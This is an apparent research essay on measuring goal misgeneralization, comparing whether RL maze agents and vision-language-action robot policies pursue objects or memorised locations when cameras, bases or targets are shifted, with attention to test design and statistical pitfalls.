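The decoys in Keys and Chests are keys, which give no reward. The agent must use one up to open each chest, so keys are useful only until it has one for each chest. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it makes sense to collect every key. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

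The return is a poor measure of this behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 30-step detour for surplus keys reduces the reward from the last chest by only about 3 per cent. A better measure is the number of surplus keys an agent collects while it could be opening a chest. Even then, a key on the way to a chest is uninformative, since picking it up takes no extra time.

The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and occasionally the agent kept trying to collect these keys for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened. This suggests that it was looking for anything that looked like a key, whether or not it could pick it up. The problem may have stayed hidden in training because keys were scarce and the agent could soon use the ones it had.

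However, the display is always in the same place, so the agent might have been drawn to the top-right corner for some other reason. Moving the display to a different corner would test this. If the agent followed it, the pictures of keys probably attracted it. The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues puts carried keys in a separate grid from keys in the maze, so the network doesn't have to tell them apart by position.

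### Controls for a forced choice

The simplest control is to run every level twice, swapping the two objects the second time. This counterbalancing stops a habit, such as turning left at the first junction, from looking like a preference for an object. The paths to the two objects should also be equally long, and neither object should lie on the way to the other. Random placement evens out distances over many levels, but an agent's choice in any one level may still reflect which object was closer.

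Agents also touch objects by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by pairing a yellow line with an invisible object, which the agent stepped on first about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treated 80 per cent as a full preference. On that scale, an agent that seeks one object in 90 per cent of levels and the other in 10 per cent would reach the first in

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

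of them. The baseline depends on the maze, so each environment needs its own. It also helps to detect avoidance. The agents trained on a red line chose it over green and blue lines more than 80 per cent of the time, which attraction to the red line alone wouldn't explain.

A test should record "neither" as an outcome. If an agent reaches A in 3 episodes, B in 1 and neither in 96, it chose A in 75 per cent of the episodes where it reached either, but it mostly ignored both. Brown and Young found that agents typically didn't pursue most objects, though agents whose training had covered more features pursued more objects.

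Levels with a single object show whether an agent that reaches neither of two objects doesn't pursue them or can't choose between them. If it reliably reaches each object alone but gets stuck when both are present, the difficulty comes from having two targets. One of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a white line lost much of its competence when a maze contained two white lines. Levels with no visible object show whether agents can search without seeing a target. Some agents came across invisible objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so they must have had some way of doing this.

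Testing each agent on more episodes doesn't make up for training too few agents. Testing one agent on a thousand levels measures its preference precisely but gives little evidence of what the same training would produce with another seed. If 10 per cent of seeds lead to an unusual preference, an experimenter needs 29 agents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer preferences require far more agents. Only one of the 512 white-line agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

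### What a preference can't show about place or direction

Suppose a mouse trains with a yellow line that is always in the top-right corner. An experimenter then tests it with a yellow gem in that corner and a red line in the bottom-left one, and later swaps the two objects. The mouse goes to the top-right corner every time, so it may be ignoring the objects. But it has also chosen each object half of the time, so unless the experimenter sorts the results by position, it will look indifferent between colour and shape.

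A strong preference that persists after counterbalancing shows that the objects matter, at least in those levels, but not how much they matter compared with a place or a direction. For example, a mouse could choose gems over lines nine times out of ten when both are equally far from its favourite corner, yet ignore both when the corner is free.

In Maze II and the mazes of Brown and Young, the goal object appeared in random positions throughout training, so going to a fixed place was never a good way to earn the reward. The results from these mazes show which features agents use once they seek objects, but not whether an agent trained with its reward in one place, like the usual CoinRun agent, would seek an object at all.

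The scoring would also hide a location goal. A mouse that ran straight to an empty corner and stayed there would count as "neither", just like one that wandered for 200 steps. To compare an object goal with a location goal, the experimenter has to record reaching the location as a separate outcome.

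## Shifting the camera or the body

An agent that keeps going to where its reward used to be could be heading for a position defined in the image it sees, relative to its body, or in the world. Moving only the reward can't distinguish these possibilities, because the old position stays the same in all three reference frames. An experimenter has to move the camera or the agent's body relative to everything else.

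### What the view makes possible

CoinRun's picture scrolls with the agent, so the agent stays the same distance from any fixed point in the picture and can never reach it. An agent that heads for the right side of the picture therefore behaves just like one that always moves right.

An experimenter could separate these two goals by drawing the agent off-centre. If each square is five pixels wide, as in the earlier example, and the agent is drawn at column 57, then column 52 is one square behind it. An agent that seeks column 52 should therefore turn back. But the agent would see little more than one square ahead, so it might run into the first saw whatever its goal.

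In the cheese mazes, the mouse sees the whole maze, and the picture stays still as the mouse moves. A spot in the picture therefore corresponds to a fixed square that the mouse can reach, so the picture and the maze share coordinates. Sliding the maze a few squares within the picture would separate the two sets of coordinates, and the next section covers the evidence on this for the cheese network.

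Earlier work with altered views had a different aim. For example, a 2020 data-augmentation study found cropping most helpful for Procgen's Maze, but it measured agents' scores, not which frame of reference their goals were fixed in.

### Predictions for a robot arm

Robot arms suit these tests better, because an experimenter can move the camera, the robot and the target separately. Suppose an arm has learned to pick up a cup, and consider only positions along one edge of the table, in centimetres. In training, the camera and the robot's base are both at 0 and the cup is at 30. Five policies would all reach it:

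- The picture-place policy steers the hand to the spot in the picture where the cup used to appear.
- The base-place policy moves the hand to 30 cm from the robot's base.
- The room-place policy moves the hand to position 30 in the room.
- The cup policy moves the hand to the cup, wherever it is.
- The old-conversion policy finds the cup in the picture, then converts its position there into a movement by a rule that is correct only for the training positions of the camera and the base.

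The table shows where the hand ends up after a move of 10 cm to the right:

| What moves | Cup's position | Picture place | Base place | Room place | Cup | Old conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Camera | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Robot | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Cup | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| All three | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

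The old-conversion policy has an object goal, yet it misses the cup when only the camera moves. The cup is then 20 cm from the camera, so the hand goes to 20. In general, if the camera, base and cup move by $c$, $b$ and $t$, the hand ends up at

$$30 + t + b - c,$$

which misses the cup by $b - c$. When the camera moves, this policy and the picture-place policy miss on opposite sides, but a success rate would count both simply as failures.

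A robot with only cameras and joint sensors can determine its coordinates in the room only from landmarks, such as the edge of the table. A simulator can supply the coordinates directly, which affects one of the results below.

### Objects that moved or disappeared

Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards, so the results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy. Demonstrations can leave a goal ambiguous, as rewards can. If the cup is in the same place in every demonstration, a policy can copy the movements perfectly without finding the cup. But a policy that only imitates never tries other movements to see which ones are rewarded, so it may be more prone to repeating a route than a policy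 trained with rewards.

A common test for these policies is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout. The standard test layouts hardly differ from those in the demonstrations.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced versions with larger changes. It tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeed in more than 90 per cent of ordinary LIBERO attempts. When objects changed places, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed every attempt. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ ranged from 8 to 38 per cent across four groups of tasks.

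Zhou and colleagues also found that when they moved an object, the arm reached for the object's old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle used to be. This is good evidence against a simple object goal in those cases. However, the camera, the base and the table all stayed put, so the old position was the same relative to all three. A route response would also have produced the same behavior.

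$\pi_{0.5}$ must have been using the target object's position to some extent, not just a memorised place. Singh and Kanjilal ran it on a part of LIBERO-PRO that slides the object along the table by set distances. Along one axis, it succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts at 7 cm, 60 per cent at 14 cm, 40 per cent at 21 cm and 11 per cent at 28 cm. An arm that reached only for the old place would hardly ever pick up an object 14 cm away.

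### Seven perturbations

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the picture. Camera changes included moving the camera up to twice as far away, swinging it around the scene by up to 75 degrees and turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. Layout changes added unfamiliar objects, moved the target or did both. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the ten policies:

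| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

The starting-pose test changes the arm's starting joint angles but leaves the base, camera and target in place. All five policies in the cup example would still reach the cup, so the fall in $\pi_0$'s success rate from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent is not evidence for any of those policies' goals. The fall could come from a route response or from a lack of training in moving from unfamiliar poses.

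A wrist camera moves with the hand, so its picture doesn't change when only the outside camera moves. This probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT did much better under camera changes than the version without a wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero, which suggests that the policies weren't just replaying movements. Three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts with only the outside camera blacked out.

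Fei and colleagues also tested the two kinds of layout change separately. Adding unfamiliar objects made little difference to half of the policies, but moving the target lowered success considerably. They conclude that the policies rely on memorised positions. That conclusion fits what Zhou and colleagues saw the arm do, but the success rates alone don't establish it.

RIPT-VLA is the closest of these policies to a reinforcement-learning agent, because part of its training used reinforcement learning. Its success rates are all within 1.5 percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT's. I see no sign here that training with rewards removes the problem by itself, although the comparison isn't controlled.

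Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes. This raised its success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under camera changes, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent under changes to the starting pose.

### Moving the camera and the base separately

LIBERO-Plus changes the arm's pose but never moves its base. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, moved the external camera, the robot's base or both by up to 10 cm. They also turned the camera by up to 10 degrees about each axis and the base by up to 15 degrees. Moving the external camera changes its picture, but not the wrist camera's picture or the movements the task requires. Moving the base leaves the table in the same place in the external camera's picture, but changes every object's position relative to the robot.

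The public version of $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 96.0 per cent of attempts without a shift. With the largest shifts, its success rate fell to 82.5 per cent for the camera, 74.0 per cent for the base and 60.5 per cent for both together.

The effect of moving the base depends on which coordinates the policy receives. LIBERO normally uses world coordinates for both the hand's position and its movements, so a memorised place remains correct when the base moves. With these coordinates, $\pi_{0.5}$'s performance fell by only 10.5 percentage points under the largest base shifts. When Li and colleagues used coordinates relative to the base, as on a real robot, it fell by 22 points. Testing only with LIBERO's usual coordinates would therefore have underestimated the problem.

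Li and colleagues developed WACO to correct for these shifts. It estimates how far the camera and the base have moved, redraws the external camera's image from the old viewpoint, and converts positions and movements to the old base coordinates. If the base has moved noticeably, it also returns the hand to its usual starting pose. WACO does this without retraining the policy, so it helps show whether a policy has lost its skill or is only using the wrong coordinates.

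For a policy with standard training, WACO raised success under the largest base shifts from 63.0 to 86.5 per cent, about the policy's normal level, so the policy evidently still had the skill to do the task. Under the largest camera shifts, success rose only from 67.5 to 73.5 per cent, and a correction using the exact shifts reached 75.0 per cent. The redrawn picture has gaps where the moved camera couldn't see something visible from the old viewpoint, so poor input may explain part of the remaining loss.

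Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can do harm. A camera that has moved 10 cm to the right and a base that has moved 10 cm to the left give the same view of the arm, because that view depends only on $c - b$. But the arm has to move differently in the two cases. In the cup example, the cup is 30 cm from the base in the first case and 40 cm in the second. When Li and colleagues attributed every change to the camera, success under the largest base shifts was 56.0 per cent, lower than with no correction. They solved this by also comparing the picture with one of the empty table.

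They ran similar tests on a real robot. To imitate a base shift, they left the robot in place and moved the table, the objects and the outside camera together by 10 cm. The standard policy's success rate fell from 92.5 to 40.0 per cent. One of the four tasks was to put a slice of toast into a toaster that had stood in the same spot in every demonstration. After the shift, the arm reached for the slot's old position in almost every trial of this task.

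The toaster was still in its usual place in the outside picture, so a policy that steered the hand to a spot in that picture should have reached it. The arm's behaviour fits two other explanations. The policy may have memorised where the slot was relative to the base, or it may have found the toaster in the picture and used the old conversion. Moving only the toaster would distinguish them, because the hand should go to the old spot if the policy memorised the slot's position and follow the toaster if it used the old conversion.

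### An object goal that depends on the camera

A policy can fail when the camera moves even if it hasn't memorised a place. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) built w²VLA, a policy that receives a map of the picture marking the target object. When they tested it on LIBERO-Plus, the simulator supplied the objects' outlines, so the policy didn't have to recognise the target itself. It succeeded in 88.6 per cent of attempts in unchanged scenes and 67.3 per cent under layout changes, but only 9.8 per cent under camera changes.

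According to Tsagkas and colleagues, w²VLA learned which hand movement goes with each position on the picture grid, and these pairs are correct only for the training camera. The policy can follow an object to a new place on the table, but when the camera moves, it uses the old conversion, as in the cup example, and reaches for the wrong place.

The two success rates alone can't establish this explanation, because the camera changes may have been harder than the layout changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) warns that the categories in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing them doesn't establish causes.

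The gap between success under camera changes and under layout changes can depend heavily on the benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which has tasks for two-armed robots, a policy trained with the ΔWAM method succeeded in 19.1 per cent of attempts under camera changes and 91.3 per cent under layout changes. On LIBERO-Plus, a policy trained with the same method scored 60.9 per cent under camera changes and 58.4 per cent under layout changes. The details of a run also matter. For $\pi_0$ under LIBERO-Plus camera changes, the paper lists 13.8 per cent and, in a rerun, 61.0 per cent.

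### Giving a policy false positions

Singh and Kanjilal changed the object positions that a policy receives without moving anything in the scene. Their system, RageVLA, has one part that turns the outside camera's picture into a list of objects and their positions, and another that uses this list, along with summaries of the pictures and the instruction, to choose movements. They trained the system on 132,610 generated trajectories, almost all of which had the objects in new places.

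They then gave each object on the list the position of the next one and left the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent in LIBERO's original layouts, and from 96.5 to 3 per cent in layouts where objects had swapped places.

Removing the list made no difference to success in the original layouts, but it lowered success to 69 per cent in the swapped layouts. The policy could apparently manage with its other inputs when the list was missing, but false positions misled it. A test that only removed the list in familiar layouts would not have shown that the policy used it.

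The results with the shuffled list are strong evidence that the listed positions affect RageVLA's movements. Singh and Kanjilal also conclude that the policy follows the positions it receives. That is plausible, but the shuffled list contradicted the pictures, and the policy would also have failed if this contradiction had merely disrupted its movements. Counting how often the hand went to the target's false position would help distinguish between these explanations.

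RageVLA succeeded in 86.5 per cent of attempts when the target was 28 cm from its usual place, compared with 10.5 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$. RageVLA had trained on far more varied layouts and also received explicit object positions, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two made the difference. RageVLA might be vulnerable to camera shifts, because it uses a known camera position to calculate where the objects are. If someone moved the camera without updating this information, the calculated object positions would be wrong.

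### Where the arm went

Experimenters should record the hand's path as well as whether the attempt succeeds, because a policy can fail after a shift for different reasons. It may go to the old place, fail to interpret the new image, or reach the object and fumble the grasp. As an invented example, suppose that after the object has moved, an arm with a location goal fails in 95 per cent of attempts and a clumsy arm with an object goal fails in 70 per cent. Seeing one failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the location goal by only about 1.4. If the hand first closes at the old place in 90 per cent of attempts under the location goal and 5 per cent under the object goal, seeing this happen once multiplies the odds by 18.

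Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a case where the path is much more informative than the score. The $\pi_{0.5}$ policy had to put a bowl on a plate that had been moved. It picked up the bowl, so it could clearly see and handle it, but it put the bowl down where the plate used to be. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often $\pi_{0.5}$ fails in this way.

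Some failures come from the test itself. Singh and Kanjilal count half of the attempts as impossible when LIBERO-PRO moves the target by 35 cm, for instance because the object is out of reach. Excluding the impossible attempts raised RageVLA's success rate along one axis from 44.5 to 83 per cent, while $\pi_{0.5}$ stayed at 0. Another LIBERO-PRO test changes the task, but the usual software can give the policy the old instruction and then check whether it achieved the new goal. In one re-evaluation that Singh and Kanjilal cite, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate rose from 4 to 26 per cent when it received the right instruction.

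If an experimenter records the hand's final position $x$ over many trials, with separate shifts of the camera, base and target, a simple fit can compare all the explanations in the cup example:

$$x = x_0 + \alpha c + \beta b + \tau t.$$

| Learned goal | $\alpha$ (camera) | $\beta$ (base) | $\tau$ (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base place | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
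| Cup | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup, with the old conversion | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A value in between, such as $\tau = 0.5$, could mean that the hand stopped halfway between the old and new places in every trial, or that it went to each place in half of the trials. The experimenter would have to look at the individual trials to tell which.

The same fit could work for a reinforcement-learning agent in an open grid, with $b$ as the shift in its starting position and $x$ as the position where it stops. A $\beta$ near 1, with the other two coefficients near 0, would suggest a route response, as in the earlier grid example.

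## When location and object goals both influence the agent

Some agents go to the old place in one level and to the object in the next. It may then be a mistake to ask which of the two is the agent's goal, because both could influence every choice it makes.

The best-studied case is a network from Langosco and colleagues' Maze I experiments, trained with the cheese at a random spot in the top-right five-by-five block of each maze. TurnTrout's team tested this network with the cheese anywhere in the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they conclude that it has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. The location goal here is to reach the maze's top-right corner, which is strictly speaking a landmark goal.

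### Decision squares

The mouse's path to the cheese and its path to the top-right corner are the same until the decision square, where they diverge.

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and reaching the cheese doesn't show which goal the mouse has. If there is a decision square, the mouse has to leave its path to the corner to get the cheese, though it could still reach cheese a step or two off the path by chance.

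The team ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes where the cheese was in the top-right five-by-five block, where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

This result is hard to explain by either goal alone. A mouse pursuing only the corner would rarely have reached the cheese, while one pursuing only the cheese should have reached it almost every time, since it did so in training. But the mouse sometimes goes to the top-right corner even when the cheese is very close, as in one maze in the blog post *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, where the cheese is three squares away.

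The remaining 28.6 per cent of runs include some in which the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, because the analysis records only whether it reached the cheese. Recording "neither" separately, as in the decoy tests, would show how often the mouse went to the corner.

### Three distances that predict the choice

To find out what the choice depends on, the team used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a set of measurements. They fitted each model on 80 per cent of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 per cent of the time, so they looked for measurements that predicted the choice more accurately than that.

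They measured distances between pairs of places in two ways, as a straight line and as the number of steps along the maze's paths. The table shows how often each distance, used alone, predicted correctly whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

| Distance between | Straight line | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and top-right block | 77.5% | 73.5% |
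| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right block | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The main analysis combined three of these distances. Let $D$ be the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $S$ the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $L$ the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. $S$ and $L$ can differ a lot, because two squares on opposite sides of a wall may be many steps apart. If $p$ is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the fitted model is

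$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.355 - 1.405\,D - 0.577\,S - 0.516\,L.$$

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of the distances is larger. The team warns against reading much into the exact sizes of the coefficients.

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4 per cent of the test mazes, making 38 per cent fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The network picks its moves at random from a set of probabilities, so the same maze can end differently on another run and no model could be right every time.

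Leaving out $D$ reduced the accuracy to 75.9 per cent, much more than leaving out either of the others. The cheese therefore seems to attract the mouse more when the cheese is near the corner, even though in all these mazes the mouse has to leave its path to the corner to reach it. A simple object goal would not depend on how close the object is to the corner.

### Separating distances that overlap

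$S$ and $L$ tend to be large in the same mazes, with a correlation of 0.886. This makes it difficult to tell which of them affects the mouse, a problem known as collinearity. The variance inflation factor measures how much less certain it makes a coefficient. For two overlapping measurements it is

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2} = \frac{1}{1-0.886^2} \approx 4.65,$$

which is above 4, the level the team treats as a warning sign. A reader of the blog post pointed out that even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading in such cases.

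The team's main check was whether the coefficients kept their signs when the regression changed. They put the six distances that had each beaten the baseline alone into one model and refitted it on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only $D$, $S$ and $L$ kept their signs throughout. (One table in the paper gives $L$ a positive coefficient in this model, which contradicts the text, so a minus sign is probably missing.) The team also tried 200 random subsets of the measurements. According to the paper, none of the three changed sign, but TurnTrout mentions a few changes for $D$ in a reply to the reader.

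These checks support $D$ and $S$ better than $L$. The three-distance model was still right 81.9 per cent of the time without $S$ and 81.7 per cent without $L$, so each can almost replace the other. With $D$ alone, accuracy fell to 77.3 per cent. The distance from the decision square to the cheese clearly matters, but these figures hardly show whether the mouse responds to steps, the straight line or both. When the team repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, $L$ didn't help predict the outcome in some of the regressions.

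Other networks gave similar results. The team fitted the three-distance model to 13 networks, whose training blocks ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients of $D$ and $S$ were negative for all 13. The coefficient of $L$ was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one, and it was most negative for the network that the team had chosen to study in detail. The strong straight-line effect may therefore be partly peculiar to that network.

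### The maze's corner or the picture's corner

Because small mazes don't fill the picture, the mouse could be attracted to the top right of the maze or the top right of the picture.

One of the team's measurements, the norm of the cheese's coordinates, depends only on where the cheese is in the picture. It is the cheese's straight-line distance from the bottom-left corner of the full 25 by 25 grid. Used alone, the norm predicted the outcome in 71.3 per cent of mazes, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", while the cheese's distance from the maze's top-right square predicted it in 77.3 per cent. At face value, these results suggest that the network judges the cheese's position relative to the maze. This would make sense, because in training the cheese was always near that corner of the maze, wherever the corner was in the picture.

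But the comparison is only weak evidence for a maze-based frame, because the norm doesn't measure how far the cheese is from the picture's top-right corner. Counting from (0, 0), cheese at (0, 24) and cheese at (16, 18) both have a norm of about 24, but the first is 24 squares from that corner and the second is 10. A fairer comparison would use the distance from the corner.

Accuracy can also miss an effect. Suppose the mouse reached the cheese 60 per cent of the time when the norm was small and 85 per cent of the time when it was large. "Cheese" would be the best guess in both cases, so knowing the norm wouldn't improve accuracy. The decision square's distance from the corner could likewise have an effect despite its poor scores.

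Maze size could also explain part of the difference between the two scores. Cheese can be far from the maze's corner only in a large maze, so $D$ partly measures size, and the mouse may do better in small mazes for other reasons. Comparing mazes of equal size would remove this problem, but the maze's corner would then always be at the same point in the picture, so the two frames would no longer differ.

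Moving one small maze around the picture would be a better test, because all distances within the maze would stay the same. If the mouse judges the cheese's position relative to the maze, its choice at the decision square shouldn't change. If it judges the position relative to the picture, it should go for the cheese more often when the maze is further up and to the right. The team's analyses don't include this test.

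Some evidence suggests that the corner attracts the mouse as a place, rather than the mouse just favouring certain directions. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks in hand-made mazes. In a maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of more than 80 per cent, which fits both explanations. They then built a maze where the mouse could go up or take a path to the left that brought it closer to the corner. It went left with a probability of 96 per cent. A preference for moving up or right does not easily explain this result, although it comes from only one maze.

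Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a subgoal, a stop on the way to the cheese. In one maze, the cheese and the top-right boundary were equally far away, and the mouse went towards the top right first. To test whether it would then go on to the cheese, they started it in the top-right corner with the cheese at the bottom left. The probability of moving down was about 51 per cent, and that of moving left, towards the cheese, was less than 10 per cent. This counts against the subgoal explanation and fits the finding that cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less.

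### Lengthening the path

A regression can't show that a longer path causes the mouse to give up on the cheese, so the team also edited mazes by hand. They moved walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping $D$ and $L$ the same. The mouse became far less likely to head for the cheese.

These tests measured the mouse's first move from the decision square, not whether it eventually reached the cheese. This matters because a mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to go wrong on a long path. If it made the right move 98 per cent of the time and a single mistake lost it the cheese, it would complete a 5-step path 90 per cent of the time and a 20-step path only 67 per cent of the time, even if the cheese influenced it equally in both cases.

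It is harder to edit a maze so that only the straight-line distance changes. The team tried a few such edits and got mixed results, so the evidence for $L$ comes mostly from the regressions.

Straight-line effects matter because they conflict with a simple account of the mouse's behaviour. Suppose the mouse assigns a fixed value $V_c$ to the cheese and $V_k$ to the corner, and discounts both by the number of steps needed to reach them. If the corner is $K$ steps from the decision square, the mouse should choose the cheese when

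$$\gamma^{S} V_c > \gamma^{K} V_k.$$

The inequality depends only on steps, so if two mazes have the same $S$ and $K$, the mouse should make the same choice in both, however far apart things look in the picture. An effect of $L$ or $D$ that remains after controlling for steps counts against this account.

The data may support one of the account's predictions, which is that a more distant corner should make the cheese relatively more attractive, so $K$ should have a positive effect. In the team's first regression, reported in the blog post, the decision square's straight-line distance from the top-right block had a positive coefficient. This puzzled the team, but a reader thought it made sense, since a mouse that has further to walk to the corner should be less inclined to go there.

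The team later dismissed this effect as a statistical artefact, partly because it was negative when they used the distance alone. But discounting could also cause this change of sign. In large mazes, both the corner and the cheese tend to be further from the decision square, so $K$ on its own may mostly reflect how far away the cheese is.

The six-distance model contains a similar clue. Because there are no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always goes through the decision square, and its length is exactly

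$$T = S + K.$$

If $S$ is held fixed, $T$ can increase only if $K$ does. The coefficient of $T$ was positive in the model that also included $S$, as we would expect if the mouse discounts. The team treats this as another unreliable sign change, and it may be one, because $T$ also overlaps with $D$. I still wouldn't rule out that the mouse takes into account the length of the path to the corner.

The simple account can't explain the effect of $D$, the most useful of the three distances. It could explain some of the effect of $L$ if the mouse is bad at judging path lengths and uses straight-line distance as a rough guide. In that case, the effect of $L$ would reflect a limit on the mouse's competence rather than an additional goal.

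### Several influences or one unusual goal

When the cheese and the corner required different moves in training, the cheese was almost always close to both the mouse and the corner. The team explains the results by suggesting that training strengthened cheese-seeking in these situations, and that this tendency weakens gradually as a new maze becomes less similar to them. The agent also tends to head for the top right, and this tendency often prevails when the cheese is far away.

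In a comment on *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, TurnTrout argues that the network must have learned more than going to the corner, since that doesn't earn full reward when the cheese is placed within a five-by-five block. But it also didn't learn to go to the cheese, the one obvious goal that would always earn the reward. TurnTrout concludes that training doesn't simply select a goal that maximises reward and leave inductive bias to break ties. Another reader replied that hardly anyone believes it does, since a network that memorised its training data would then usually be selected.

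This argument works against a pure corner goal and a pure cheese goal, but it doesn't exclude a single goal of a less obvious kind. The team concedes this and describes one. Suppose that on every turn the mouse gets some value from being near the top-right corner and a constant extra value if it is on the cheese. One way to write this is

$$u = \frac{k}{1+d} + c\,[\text{on the cheese}],$$

where $d$ is the mouse's distance from the corner and the bracket is 1 on the cheese and 0 elsewhere. The mouse also discounts later turns and doesn't know that touching the cheese ends the episode.

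If we ignore travel time, a mouse that stays in the corner gets $k$ per turn and one that stays on the cheese gets $c + k/(1+d)$. The cheese is the better choice if

$$c > k\,\frac{d}{1+d}.$$

With $c = 0.8k$, this holds when the cheese is less than 4 squares from the corner. The mouse would go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, even though its goal was the same in all of them. Discounting would also make it less willing to walk a long way to the cheese. This one function therefore accounts for the effects of both $D$ and $S$, the two best-supported distances.

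This function doesn't account for $L$, the weakest of the three effects, so the choice between it and a mixture depends partly on $L$. The team doubts that such functions will predict the mouse's detailed behaviour well but thinks they deserve a fair test. The team also describes its statistics as not fully rigorous.

Recording one choice per maze can't show whether the mouse's priorities change on the way, but recording its preferred move from every square could. A mouse with one stable goal shouldn't walk towards the corner from one square and then turn back for the cheese from the next. If the mouse did this in many mazes, that would be better evidence for a mixture of goals than another regression on decision squares.

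Measurements inside the network support the conclusion that the cheese affects the mouse's choices. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identifies 11 channels, or sets of internal values, that track the cheese's position. The team replaced these values with those from other mazes and checked the mouse's most likely move at 200 decision squares. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

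### Whether stronger agents have simpler goals

One critic of the mixture view thought the network might be too weak for us to learn much from it about more capable agents. The critic expected a single-goal description to become simpler and more accurate as agents improve. The critic proposed testing this by giving the same training to DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, and offered even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes.

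TurnTrout replied that the network was already strong enough for the task. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. TurnTrout expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90 per cent.

These replies show that the network had mastered its training task, but they don't quite answer the critic, because a network can get a perfect score in training without planning. TurnTrout agreed that a systematic search for paths would be very awkward to implement in networks of this kind. An agent built to plan might generalise differently from the same training.

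The critic also suspected that a small change to the training, such as sometimes placing the cheese in a block at the bottom right, would produce a mouse that simply seeks cheese. TurnTrout first guessed that a mouse trained this way would go far to the right when it missed the cheese. This experiment would help settle the disagreement, because a success rate near 100 per cent would leave no mixture of goals to explain.

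The 13 networks already provide some evidence. Langosco and colleagues found that networks trained with larger blocks did better when the cheese was elsewhere, which fits the critic's view. But the coefficient of $D$ was −1.726 for the network trained with a 15 by 15 block, compared with −1.278 for the 5 by 5 block. More varied training reduced the failures, but the remaining ones still tended to happen when the cheese was far from the corner.

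### Detour tests

A detour test measures how many extra steps an agent will take to reach a cue, such as a piece of cheese. The experimenter places the cue off the agent's path to another destination and varies the length of the detour. If the agent repeatedly takes the detour, the cue must matter to it at least as much as avoiding the extra steps. An agent that keeps to its path may still value the cue, but less than it values avoiding those steps. By testing several cues, the experimenter can find out which of them matter to the agent and roughly how much.

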